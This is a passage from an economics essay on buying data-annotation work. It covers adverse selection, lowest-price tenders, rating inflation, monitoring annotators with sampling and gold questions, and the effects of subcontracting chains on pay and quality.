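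The 2011 version also departs from Akerlof's model because the good annotators don't leave the market. Established buyers find and keep them. Ipeirotis illustrates this with invented numbers. A buyer who knows nothing about the annotators needs 13 of them, each 80% accurate, to reach 99% accuracy by majority vote. At $1 an hour each, that costs $13. Once the buyer has learned which annotators are 99% accurate, it can hire one of them for $4 an hour. A new competitor that offers $1 attracts mainly the 80% annotators and pays $13 for the same result. If it offers $4, it attracts everyone but can't tell who is good, so it still needs 13 annotators and pays $52. In this example, the market works well for established buyers but badly for new buyers and for annotators who haven't yet proved themselves.

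Akerlof expected merchants to profit by recognising good cars and vouching for them. Similarly, an annotation company that can pick out careful annotators could pay 10 cents for a label and sell it for up to 14, provided that buyers trust its judgement.

Ipeirotis's estimate of how much good annotators should earn is too high for many buyers of training data. He says a 99% accurate annotator should earn 13 times as much as an 80% accurate one, because it takes the combined vote of 13 annotators at 80% to match one at 99%. That is right if the buyer needs every answer to be correct. If the labels are for training and the errors are random, the better label is worth only about 2.7 times as much under the noise formula.

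Amazon did offer buyers one signal of quality, a "Masters" qualification for selected annotators. Its blog gave an example in which Masters were 99% accurate on average and the wider pool 90%, and buyers paid only 20% more for Masters. Ipeirotis thought this a great bargain, because it takes five annotators at 90% to match one at 99%. The small premium supports his view that the market underpaid good work. However, if the 90% figure was realistic, most careful annotators had not left. In *Towards Building a High-Quality Workforce with Mechanical Turk* (2011), the review site Yelp, which used the platform to check corrections to business listings, reported finding many high-quality annotators but also many spammers. Unlike later studies of the platform, neither Amazon's blog nor Yelp's paper tracks the same measure of quality over time.

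### What a lowest-price tender adds

In the basic lemons model, a buyer chooses blindly. A buyer who always takes the lowest bid does worse, because this selects for whatever made the bid low. Suppose half the vendors are careful and half careless, with the same costs as before, so careless vendors can bid 6 cents and careful ones can't go below 10. Inviting more bids to get a better deal then makes a careless winner more likely. The chance that at least one bidder is careless is 75% with two vendors chosen at random and 97% with five.

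Even if every vendor is careful, the lowest bid may come from the one that most underestimated its costs. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five vendors would each spend 10 cents a label, but have to estimate that cost from a few sample images. If their estimates are spread evenly between 8 and 12 cents, the lowest will average about 8.7. A vendor that adds a small profit to that estimate and bids 9 will win the order and lose a cent on every label. It must then absorb the loss, take less care or ask for more money.

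Some vendors bid low because they expect to ask for more money later. Suppose a label costs the vendor 8 cents if the images are simple and 12 if they are crowded, and both are equally likely. A vendor that intends to finish the job either way must bid at least 10 cents to break even on average. One that is willing to walk away can bid 9, make a cent per label if the images are simple, and otherwise refuse to continue unless the buyer pays 12. The buyer accepts the 9-cent bid and pays 10.5 cents on average. Vendors have many chances to reopen the price because labelling guidelines often change halfway through an order.

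### Roadworks in Turin

The best evidence on such tenders comes from public works in Italy. Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, studied what happened when two authorities began to award contracts to the lowest bidder. Before 2003, Italian authorities had to award most contracts worth less than about €5 million through auctions in which a formula excluded any bid too far below the average, so the lowest bid almost never won. After a case of collusion became public, the Municipality of Turin switched to lowest-price auctions in January 2003, and the County of Turin followed two months later. The central government then challenged the change in court, which stopped other authorities from copying it until 2006.

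Decarolis compared the change in Turin's results with the change over the same period at similar authorities in northern Italy that had kept the old auctions. The contracts were mostly for simple road repairs, with maximum prices of between €300,000 and €5 million set in advance by the authority.

| Effect of switching to the lowest price | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid, as a share of the maximum price | 12–14 points lower | about 8 points lower |
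| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | 4–7 points higher | about a third of the municipality's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay, as a share of the contract's duration | 19–39 points longer | about a third of the municipality's increase, not statistically significant |
| Time taken to choose a winner | 24–34 days longer | 35–59 days longer |

The municipality saved about €180,000 per auction at the bidding stage. It then lost between a third and a half of that to overruns, according to the detailed estimates. The abstract, which Decarolis kept when the paper appeared in a journal in 2014, gives the loss as at least half. Either way, the municipality probably still spent less than before, but its roads took longer to finish.

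The county seems to have avoided most of the trouble by examining bids more closely. Authorities could ask a bidder to justify its price and reject an offer that seemed unrealistically low. In a separate set of auctions from 2006 to 2011, they rejected the lowest bid in about a tenth of the lowest-price auctions. Decarolis concludes that such screening prevents the decline in performance but costs about a third of the initial saving. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it comes from only two authorities. The county also had less money to spend on overruns, which may have discouraged contractors from asking for more.

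Labelling vendors face the same temptations to underbid, so the effect should run in the same direction, though its size may differ. Turin's old auctions were uncompetitive and partly rigged, so the switch probably cut prices by more than a new tender would in a market that was already competitive. A city with a half-dug road also has little choice but to negotiate, while a buyer with half its images labelled can give the rest to another vendor if it can afford to train new annotators. The largest gap in the evidence is that Decarolis had no data on how well contractors built the roads. Customers can see overruns and delays, but a labelling vendor that has bid too low can take less care, which is much harder to detect.

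### Software contracts in India

Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, studied a market more like labelling, using data on 230 custom software projects by 125 Indian firms. Nobody knows how difficult such a project is until work begins, and when it runs late, each side can blame the other. As Olken (2008) explains in *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1*, a fixed price makes the software firm pay for overruns, which protects the client from a bad firm but lets the client keep asking for changes. Payment for time and materials puts the risk on the client, so the client will agree to it only with a firm it trusts. The model therefore predicts that older firms and those working for a repeat client will get more time-and-materials contracts.

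Banerjee and Duflo found that both the contracts and the final split of costs between client and firm varied with signs of the firm's reputation, even after they allowed for differences between projects, clients and firms. But the study is observational, so trusted firms may have had easier projects in ways the data didn't record.

These results show how buyers coped with uncertainty about quality, not that good firms left the market. Clients used contracts to protect themselves from firms they didn't know, so even a good young firm had to carry more risk until it had a record. A new annotation company could plausibly be treated the same way, and be paid only for accepted batches while an established rival bills by the hour. The comparison is weaker for quality itself, because a client usually notices a late or broken program sooner than a wrong label.

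### Testing vendors before the order

The simplest remedy is to pay several vendors for a small batch and check it carefully. Suppose a buyer orders 200 labels from each of five vendors at 10 cents each, then pays an expert 50 cents to check each label. The test costs $600. That adds 0.12 cents per label to an order of 500,000, far less than the 4 cents of value a careful label creates, but it adds 12 cents per label to an order of 5,000, which makes the test not worth doing. Adverse selection should therefore be worse for small buyers, unless they can rely on tests that someone else has paid for.

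Like a spot check at delivery, a pilot can give the wrong result when a vendor's error rate is close to the buyer's limit. Even if the buyer allows no more than six mistakes in 200 labels, a vendor with a 5% error rate will pass about one time in eight. A vendor may also give the pilot to its best people and the main order to others.

Yelp vetted its annotators with test tasks before giving them real ones. Ipeirotis described crowdsourcing as mainly a way to interview many people at once, and he advised buyers to find the best annotators quickly, pay them well and keep them. A properly paid pilot makes the buyer bear the cost of testing. Ipeirotis pointed out that annotators had been bearing it, because they worked at low rates for each new buyer until they had proved themselves again.

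Certification could spread the cost of testing across many buyers. Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, examined 95 Indian software firms and concluded that certification to the ISO quality standard helped firms grow. They also found some evidence that certified firms earned more for their size. Most firms regarded the certificate as a marketing ploy, though some went on to improve their methods. Such a certificate shows a labelling buyer that the vendor has procedures, but the buyer still has to check whether those procedures produce correct labels.

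### Paying enough that cheating costs the vendor

A buyer can also offer more than careful work costs, and stop ordering if the vendor ever delivers careless work. The vendor then has a profitable contract to lose. Olken sets out the condition from a model by the economist Jean Tirole. If L is the chance that the relationship ends after any given batch for unrelated reasons, a vendor that stays careful can expect to deliver 1/L batches in total. With the costs used above, careful work pays better than cheating once and losing the contract when:

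(price − 10) ÷ L ≥ price − 4

The left side is the profit from staying careful, and the right side is the profit from one careless batch. If the vendor expects five batches, L is 0.2 and the price must be at least 11.5 cents. With twenty expected batches, about 10.3 cents is enough. With two, the price would have to be 16 cents, more than a careful label is worth, so this remedy can't work for short contracts. A buyer that puts every batch out to tender has the same problem, because winning one batch gives the vendor little reason to expect the next.

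This calculation assumes that the buyer always notices a careless batch before ordering another. If the buyer notices only half the time, the price needed for a five-batch relationship rises from 11.5 cents to 13. If the buyer never inspects the work, a high price gives the vendor no reason to be careful.

A price premium also puts new vendors at a disadvantage. In a version of the model where some suppliers are always dishonest, the buyer pays newcomers nothing at first. Dishonest suppliers have no reason to accept this, while good ones can recover the loss later. A very low bid may therefore come from a good new vendor trying to build a reputation. Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016), in *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, found similar behaviour in data on a quarter of the sellers on Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. New sellers cut their prices to gain sales and ratings, which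 reduced their revenue and their chances of survival. A better reputation brought higher returns only to established sellers. Some good vendors may go out of business before they benefit from their record.

### Why ratings lose information

Public ratings let buyers learn from one another, which should solve the problem that Ipeirotis described, but ratings can become less useful over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for work such as programming and data entry. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

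Ratings might have risen because workers improved, so the researchers looked for other measures of employer satisfaction. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. The private ratings fell during that time, while the public ones for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars in public. Employers who called the work "terrible" in written comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Using a model that predicted ratings from the comments, the researchers estimated that more than half of the rise in ratings over six years was inflation.

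Filippas and colleagues think employers inflate ratings because a bad one harms the worker and may lead to complaints. As low ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, so employers become even less willing to give them. The platform in effect tested this when it began to publish averages of the private ratings. Workers couldn't tell who had given which score, which made retaliation difficult, but the private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the comments changed little. The published version of the study (2022) reports rising ratings in five online marketplaces.

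An inflated rating still holds some information. Suppose half of annotators are careful and get five stars on 95% of jobs, while the other half are careless and get five stars on 75%. A single five-star rating raises the chance that an annotator is careful from 50% to only 56%, but ten in a row raise it to 91%. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of how buyers rate sellers to eBay data and a survey. They found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, despite biased ratings.

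That is encouraging for platforms where annotators do many jobs, but less so for a vendor with a few large clients. Labelling buyers also usually rate the work before training a model on it, whereas an eBay buyer knows within days whether the parcel was as described. Even an honest rating of labelling work may therefore measure punctuality and politeness better than accuracy.

Bad sellers can also damage the reputation of good ones. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, argue that eBay buyers judge the whole site by single transactions, so other sellers lose business when one disappoints a customer. They propose that platforms use their own data to identify better sellers and promote them. A crowdsourcing platform could do this with accuracy scores on gold questions, which buyers have less reason to inflate than star ratings.

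### Scoring quality in the tender

A buyer can score competing bids on quality as well as price, but the scoring formula determines whether this has any effect. Suppose a tender gives 60 points for quality and 40 for price. A careful vendor bids 10.5 cents and has 98% accuracy, and a careless one bids 4.5 cents and has 90%. If quality points are 60 times accuracy, the careful vendor gets 58.8 and the careless one 54. If the lowest bid gets all 40 price points and others get proportionally fewer, the careful vendor gets 17.1. The careless vendor wins by 94 points to 75.9, even though most of the points were for quality.

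An advantage of 8 percentage points in accuracy earns fewer than 5 tender points, however much the errors cost the buyer. Buyers would do better to estimate what each vendor's labels are worth and subtract the bid. With the values from the lemons example, the net benefit per label is 14 − 10.5 = 3.5 cents for the careful vendor and 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 cents for the careless one, so the careful vendor wins.

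The accuracy figures also have to come from work that the buyer has checked. If both vendors merely promise 98%, they get the same quality points and the lower price wins again. A buyer could also use Turin's other safeguard and ask an unusually cheap vendor to explain its price. At 45 seconds a box and 4 cents a box, each labeller brings in $3.20 an hour, which has to cover wages, managers and checking. That may be enough in some countries. Where it is not, the vendor should have to explain how it plans to label boxes faster.

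## Effort after the contract is signed, and how buyers check it

A vendor that can do careful work may decide not to once it has won the order. If careful labels cost it 10 cents each and careless ones cost 4 cents, as in the lemons example, every label it rushes adds 6 cents to its profit unless the buyer notices. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side of a contract can cut its effort because the other side can't see it. Choosing a better vendor doesn't remove the problem, since a skilled vendor also saves money by rushing.

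### Paying for speed when care is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many firms pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. They answered that most jobs have several parts, which compete for the worker's attention. If an employer can easily count output but not judge its quality, a piece rate may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

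In the main version of their model, how burdensome workers find the job depends only on the total attention they give to all the tasks, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Suppose an annotator needs 30 seconds to draw a box and another 15 to check it. In an eight-hour shift she can draw 640 checked boxes or 960 unchecked ones. If her employer pays a bonus of 1 cent for every box beyond 640, she earns an extra $3.20 a day by skipping all the checks. On a fixed wage she earns nothing extra by skipping them. The model assumes people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Where that is true and care is hard to measure, the best contract can be a fixed wage.

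Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Annotation companies do something similar by having quality analysts check the labels, but the analysts may be rushed too. One annotator interviewed by Wang and colleagues had a target of 65 images a day, while the quality analysts' target was 250. In an eight-hour day, an analyst would have less than two minutes to check an image that the annotator had about seven minutes to label.

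A buyer can also hire its own annotators. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tend to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when some aspects of sales performance are hard to measure.

### Cuts the contract does not forbid

A buyer can't write a contract that lists everything that affects quality. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled what happens when a government hires a private company to run a service, such as a prison, under an incomplete contract. The contractor can look for ways to cut costs, such as hiring cheaper guards, and for ways to improve the service, and the contract is vague enough to allow both. The contractor keeps everything it saves and ignores the harm to quality. But to get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that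 they split the gain equally.

The same reasoning applies to a labelling vendor considering dropping its second round of review. Suppose that reorganising the work takes effort worth 0.5 cents a label, saves 1 cent and makes each label worth 0.8 cents less to the buyer. The vendor gains 0.5 cents, but the two sides together lose 0.3. The vendor could instead spend effort worth 0.6 cents a label on a better drawing tool that would make each label worth 1 cent more. The two sides together would gain 0.4 cents, but the vendor's half of the added value is only 0.5 cents, which wouldn't cover its effort, so it doesn't build the tool.

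Employees in the model need permission for any change and get at most half of the net benefit, so an in-house team wouldn't make either change. In general, a contractor has a stronger incentive than an employee both to cut costs and to improve quality. Hart and colleagues conclude that private supply is usually cheaper but may be of higher or lower quality.

The model fits labelling only loosely, because it assumes that the government can't switch contractors during the contract, whereas a labelling buyer often can, which gives the vendor more reason to protect quality. Annotation companies still make cuts of this kind. One annotator told Wang and colleagues that employers preferred new graduates for long projects because experienced people cost more.

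### How much checking keeps a vendor careful

Careful work pays if:

chance of a check × penalty ≥ effort saved

Carelessness saves 6 cents a label here. If the only penalty is losing a 10-cent payment, the buyer must check 60% of the labels. If it checks 2%, the penalty must be $3, or thirty times the price of the label.

Those figures hold only if a check always exposes carelessness, but a rushed label is often right. Suppose careful labels are wrong 5% of the time and rushed ones 15%. Rushing then raises the chance of a mistake by only ten percentage points, so the penalty for each mistake must be ten times as large: 60 cents if the buyer checks every label, or $30 if it checks 2% of them. Few vendors would agree to pay $30 for a mistake in a 10-cent label.

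A buyer can do much better by accepting or rejecting whole batches. Suppose it pays 12 cents a label for batches of 1,000, checks 50 labels from each and rejects the batch if it finds more than five errors. A careful vendor spends $100 on a batch and gets 5% of the labels wrong. The buyer rejects about 4% of such batches, so the vendor expects to receive about $115 for each. A careless vendor spends $40 and gets 15% wrong. The buyer accepts only about 22% of these batches, so the vendor expects about $26. Careful work is more profitable even though the buyer checks only one label in twenty, because six errors in the sample cost the vendor the whole $120.

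This fails if the buyer lets the vendor resubmit rejected work and checks it no more thoroughly the next time. A vendor that can submit the same careless batch up to three times will pass 52% of the time. Its expected profit is then about $23, compared with $20 for careful work. The buyer should therefore check a larger sample of resubmitted work or charge for the extra inspection.

### What a sample can reveal

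Even without resubmission, a sample of 50 is too small to separate good work from mediocre work. The table shows how often a batch would pass under two rules.

| Buyer's rule | Batch with 5% errors | Batch with 10% errors | Batch with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 50, accept up to 5 errors | 96% | 62% | 22% |
| Check 100, accept up to 9 errors | 97% | 45% | 6% |

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose such a rule, using a method that the US military first applied to equipment deliveries. The buyer picks an error rate it would accept and a higher one it would refuse. It then decides how often it can tolerate rejecting a good batch or accepting a bad one, and calculates the smallest sample that meets those limits. This can take up to 50% fewer checks than measuring the error rate with similar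 certainty. The buyer can often reduce the number further by starting with a small sample and drawing a second only if the first is inconclusive. However, the method only shows whether to accept the batch, and a buyer that wants to compare the value of two vendors' labels needs to measure their error rates.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but mistakes in one photograph may have a common cause, such as bad light or a misread rule. A buyer can therefore learn less from checking fifty boxes in ten photographs than from checking fifty boxes in fifty photographs. Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole images rather than individual boxes.

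Researchers who publish datasets are often less careful than this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Most of the reported rates came from samples, with a median size of 200, and no publication gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The median error rate was 6%. In a sample of 200, that is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 10%. Commercial buyers may check more thoroughly, since they can refuse to pay.

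### Gold questions and how they fail

Gold questions make checking cheaper because a program can mark them, but someone has to write them first. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the research, calls this difficult and costly, and mentions a proposal to generate new questions from labels already known to be correct. For tasks with objective answers, *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) suggests replacing gold questions with a hierarchy in which a supervisor sits at the top and annotators in the layers below check one another.

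Because gold questions are expensive, buyers are tempted to reuse them. If 50 annotators share an order for 500,000 boxes equally, and 5% of each person's tasks are gold questions, each annotator sees 500 of them. If the buyer has only 100 different gold questions, each annotator sees every one about five times. Real tasks don't repeat, so an annotator who recognises a photograph can take care over that one and rush the rest. The buyer then sees an excellent score, but none of the rushed work is checked. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes problems when annotators flag repeated gold questions, and Tseng and colleagues advise managers to keep replacing them.

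*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* also cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels an annotator provides. For 10,000 labels, that is 100 gold questions, or 1% of the work, far below the 5% that Tseng and colleagues recommend. The rule is meant for estimating accuracy, and deterring carelessness may take more gold questions. At 1%, the penalty under the inspection condition must be $6 to outweigh a saving of 6 cents, even if every careless answer is wrong.

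Annotators can also recognise a gold question by its form. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports a test with 90 annotators on Prolific, who chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Some gold questions looked like ordinary comparisons but had clear answers. Others contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. For each kind, the researchers took the annotators who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one, and compared their accuracy on the remaining work. The difference was larger with the realistic questions, so those questions identified careful annotators better. The experiment did not test whether a bonus tied to those questions makes people more careful.

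A wrong answer key causes a different problem by penalising annotators who answer correctly. The researchers chose the realistic questions by using a reward model to find comparisons where one answer was clearly better. In the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest, the model agreed with the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. Some answers could still be wrong, so the researchers suggest that experts review the questions. Suppose 2 of 20 gold questions have the wrong answer, and an annotator needs 19 to earn a bonus. Someone who answers every question correctly scores 18 and loses the bonus. To earn it, annotators have to learn to give at least one of the wrong answers, and they may then repeat that mistake throughout the order.

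### Checking choices that have no right answer

Most preference comparisons are less clear-cut, and an expert who re-rates a sample may disagree with a careful annotator. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many labels an expert would have to check to tell whether an annotator was concentrating or often guessing. For three of four public datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500 labels, even under favourable assumptions. For a weekly assessment of an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to redo between a tenth and half of them. The fourth dataset had mostly clear-cut comparisons and needed far fewer checks.

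Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some of the same pairs twice. Suppose one annotator thinks about every pair, while another thinks about 80% of them and guesses the rest. Annotators who think about a pair give the same answer twice 95% of the time. On a typical pair, they and an expert each have a 75% chance of choosing the more popular answer. In the researchers' model, the diligent annotator would agree with the expert on 62.5% of pairs and the other on 60%, a difference that is hard to detect. But the diligent annotator would repeat her own answers 95% of the time, and the other only 86%.

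Checking labellers for consistency works only if careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will be perfectly consistent, so a buyer still needs some gold questions on which the longer answer is clearly worse.

The buyer also has to decide how to base pay on these scores. A common method is a bonus for reaching a pass mark, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows mathematically that extra checks improve this scheme less than one might expect. As the score becomes more precise, annotators can safely reduce their effort until they are just above the mark. Liu and colleagues find that extra checks help more when pay rises steadily with the score. By their formulas, going from 100 checks to 400 removes about 75% of the loss caused by imperfect monitoring if pay rises steadily, compared with about 56%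 under a pass mark. These results are theoretical and assume that annotators understand the scheme and adjust their effort to get the most out of it.

### When a model gives the first answer

Many labelling tools now propose an answer for the annotator to accept or correct. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that better proposals make it more expensive to reward care. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, and checking an answer properly takes 6 cents' worth of effort. An annotator who accepts every answer will be 98% accurate, so a bonus for correct labels rewards checking only in the other 2% of cases. The bonus must therefore be at least $3, and the buyer has to pay it on nearly every label. If the model's error rate falls to 0.5%, the minimum bonus rises to $12.

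Yin and colleagues extend a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon, proving that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as the model's errors disappear. The minimum grows much more slowly for complicated schemes than for a simple bonus, so a clever design might save a lot of money. The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so a vendor that can afford to put down a deposit and lose it over mistakes could be an exception.

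Their solution is to plant mistakes. For example, the buyer could show a deliberately wrong answer in 5% of tasks and pay $1.20 for each one the annotator corrects. Checking then earns the annotator an average of 6 cents a label, however accurate the model is. The buyer can create these tasks by altering good answers or reusing the model's past mistakes. Like other gold questions, they stop working if annotators can recognise them.

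The buyer still has to decide whether the checking is worth 6 cents per label. When the model is right 98% of the time, checking costs $3 for each real mistake found. By the noise formula, removing 2% random errors makes a training label only about 8.5% more valuable, so the extra checking is worthwhile only if each example costs about 70 cents or more. Checking is easier to justify for test labels, and for training data where the model keeps making the same mistake.

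### From the pilot to full production

Buyers often judge a vendor by its pilot, but conditions can change once the main order begins. At the annotation companies Wang and colleagues studied, one annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 65, which cut the time available for each image in an eight-hour day from 16 minutes to about seven. Another annotator had the same target for outlining everything in an image, pixel by pixel, as for drawing simple boxes. People who missed their targets had to catch up without overtime pay, while those who consistently met them got praise but no bonus.

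People also get faster with practice, so higher targets don't prove that quality fell. One annotator spent two weeks working out the software's keyboard shortcuts and became much more productive. Tseng and colleagues tell managers to expect this kind of improvement, so production work can be better than the pilot.

Workers in the United States report similar pressure. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers. Of those whose employers estimated how long a task should take, more than half felt that the time was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had too little training for. The survey comes from a union that campaigns for these workers, and it records their opinions rather than their error rates.

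Turnover is another possible cause of decline. Managers told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. If the average is 15 months, a team of 100 will replace about 40 people during a six-month order. Suppose new annotators mislabel 8% of items in their first month and everyone else mislabels 3%. About seven people are new in any month, so turnover raises the team's error rate by only a third of a percentage point. The greater danger is that newcomers copy a colleague's misunderstanding, which would turn one person's mistake into a systematic error.

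Buyers can cause label quality to decline by leaving instructions unclear. A small pilot is unlikely to include every awkward case, so annotators meet many of them for the first time in production. In the companies Wang and colleagues studied, annotators had no direct contact with the people who would use the data. Questions the team couldn't settle went through managers to the client, and the answers came back the same way. Tseng and colleagues advise managers to put every rule change in writing with the date it takes effect, so the buyer can tell which labels may need correcting.

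If a vendor's best people mislabel 2% of items in the pilot and the team that takes over mislabels 6%, a larger pilot won't reveal the difference, because it will only measure the first team more precisely. The claim that vendors switch teams this way is an inference from their incentives. The evidence for rising targets, skipped training and turnover is better, since it comes from interviews with the people involved, but most of the annotators labelled images for the car industry in India. Wang and colleagues did not compare error rates in pilots and in production, so their study can't show whether quality declined, or by how much.

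Checking throughout the order protects the buyer whatever causes the poor labels. Wang and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who regularly used hidden tests for this. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a buyer can check less if a vendor's error rate is lower than expected. Checking less saves money, but a vendor that expects it has a reason to be careful at the start and relax later. If the buyer halves the number of checks, it has to double the penalty to keep the same deterrent.

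## Undisclosed subcontracting and rented accounts

A buyer can check labels and penalise the vendor for bad ones, but the vendor may have passed the work to another company, whose annotators never hear of the penalty. Often the buyer has agreed to the subcontracting. A maker of driver-assistance software, for example, might let its American vendor use a firm in Madagascar to label photographs of French streets. If the vendor instead sends the photographs there without telling the buyer, only the vendor knows who is labelling them. Sometimes even the vendor doesn't know, because an annotator has let someone else work on her account, as a favour to a relative or for a share of the pay.

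One order can involve all of these arrangements. The buyer may approve a subcontractor that secretly hires another firm, and one of that firm's annotators may share a login with a cousin.

### What each tier does to pay and instructions

Suppose a buyer pays $20 an hour, and each firm between it and the annotator keeps 30% of what it receives. Suppose also that each firm takes half a working day to pass on a message in either direction, and loses or garbles one correction in ten.

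| Firms between buyer and annotator | Annotator's hourly pay | Time to get an answer from the buyer | Corrections that arrive intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14.00 | 1 day | 90% |
| 2 | $9.80 | 2 days | 81% |
| 3 | $6.86 | 3 days | 73% |

Each firm's 30% covers managers, offices, software and checking as well as profit. But because each firm takes a percentage, annotators receive only part of any increase the buyer offers. With three firms in the chain, a buyer that offers an extra dollar an hour to attract better annotators raises their pay by only 34 cents. It would have to offer an extra $2.92 an hour to raise their pay by a full dollar.

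A vendor's cut can also turn a fair price into one that covers only careless work. In the lemons example, careful labels cost 10 cents to make and were worth 14 cents to the buyer. If the buyer pays 12 cents and the vendor keeps 30%, the subcontractor gets 8.4 cents and can't afford to be careful. For the subcontractor to receive 10 cents, the buyer would have to pay about 14.3 cents, more than the label is worth. However, a subcontractor with lower costs might make careful labels for 7 cents, and then everyone gains, so the length of the chain matters less than whether the last subcontractor is paid enough to do careful work.

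Slow answers cause a different problem, because annotators have to guess while they wait. At the earlier rate of 640 checked boxes a day per annotator, a team of 50 draws 96,000 boxes in the three days it takes to get an answer. If 1% of those boxes depend on the answer, the team guesses at 960. A lost correction is worse because the whole team keeps making the same mistake, which makes the label errors systematic.

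Annotators may also be reluctant to send objections up the chain. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study of two annotation companies, found that every project followed the client's requirements, and that annotators and managers generally assumed the client knew exactly how to label the data. A buyer may therefore not be told about gaps in its guideline.

### The price OpenAI paid Sama

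The best-known figures on how much of the contract price reaches annotators come from a Time magazine investigation in January 2023. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with annotators in Kenya, to label violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. According to a summary by MobileSyrup, the contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the annotators took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that price.

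Sama told Time that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, the annotators' pay and benefits, and the quality analysts and team leaders who worked only on this project. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Comparing the $12.50 with the annotators' wages also overstates Sama's share, because the wages are after tax, as BigDATAwire notes for the lowest-paid group. The published figures don't show how much of the difference was profit.

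Sama employed these annotators directly, so the gap is not evidence of hidden subcontracting. It does show that annotators can receive little even when the chain is short, since they took home less than the 34% of the price that would remain after three firms in turn each kept 30%. Fairwork (2023), a research project that rates working conditions, credits Sama with about 24 later changes, including a guaranteed living wage and an end to unpaid overtime.

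### Why vendors subcontract

A vendor often has good reasons to pass work on. For example, an order might include a language that none of its staff speak. Recruiting and supervising a new team would cost $15,000 on top of wages, while a local firm that already has a team would do the work and keep 30% of the price. If the wages come to $10,000, the local firm's share is about $4,300, far less than the $15,000 for a new team. Building a team is cheaper only if the wages exceed $35,000. The local firm can also start sooner, and its managers know the labour law and can explain the guideline in the annotators' own language.

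*Where does AI come from?* (2025) finds that AI companies buy data work through arrangements ranging from open marketplaces to stable, firm-like suppliers, each suited to particular kinds of work. In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) show how a closely managed supplier can work well. They interviewed 26 annotators and eight employees of French start-ups about two products that both relied on annotators in Madagascar.

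One project was a start-up's canteen till that recognises the food on a tray. New dishes kept appearing, so the annotation guide was never finished. Annotators took difficult cases to their team leaders, who asked the start-up about them in a shared chat channel. The start-up's managers had rejected Mechanical Turk because of its poor quality. They wanted people who would build up expertise, and some annotators began to specialise in particular kinds of dish.

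The other product was supposed to detect shoplifting automatically from shop cameras. In practice, annotators worked shifts that covered nights and weekends, watching clips of six to eight seconds and labelling each one in less than a minute. Le Ludec and colleagues suspect that the software only detected human figures and that people did the rest. When the annotators noticed shoppers hiding goods in their clothes and had no label for it, their managers told the start-up, which added one.

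In both cases, the annotators could communicate fairly directly with the client, which a long or secret chain of subcontractors would have prevented. The study doesn't measure accuracy, though, and the managers who praised the supplier had chosen it themselves. They also had little reason to keep improving the annotation, since it made up only 1–5% of project costs, and the canteen start-up's chief executive saw no point in discussing it endlessly once it worked.

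The same researchers describe longer subcontracting chains in The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. They interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and surveyed 296 data workers. When companies ran short of staff, they passed work to informal businesses. Most workers earned between €96 and €126 a month, while team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much. The researchers call the workers' wages tiny even by Malagasy standards and partly blame the long subcontracting chain.

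### Brokers in China

Brokers can make a subcontracting chain longer than the buyer realises. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) reports on fieldwork at eleven Chinese sites between 2019 and 2024, including 192 interviews. Three of the sites were brokerage companies. Brokerages typically had about 20 employees and had raised venture capital to automate annotation. They took orders from large technology companies and often passed the labelling on to places with lower wages.

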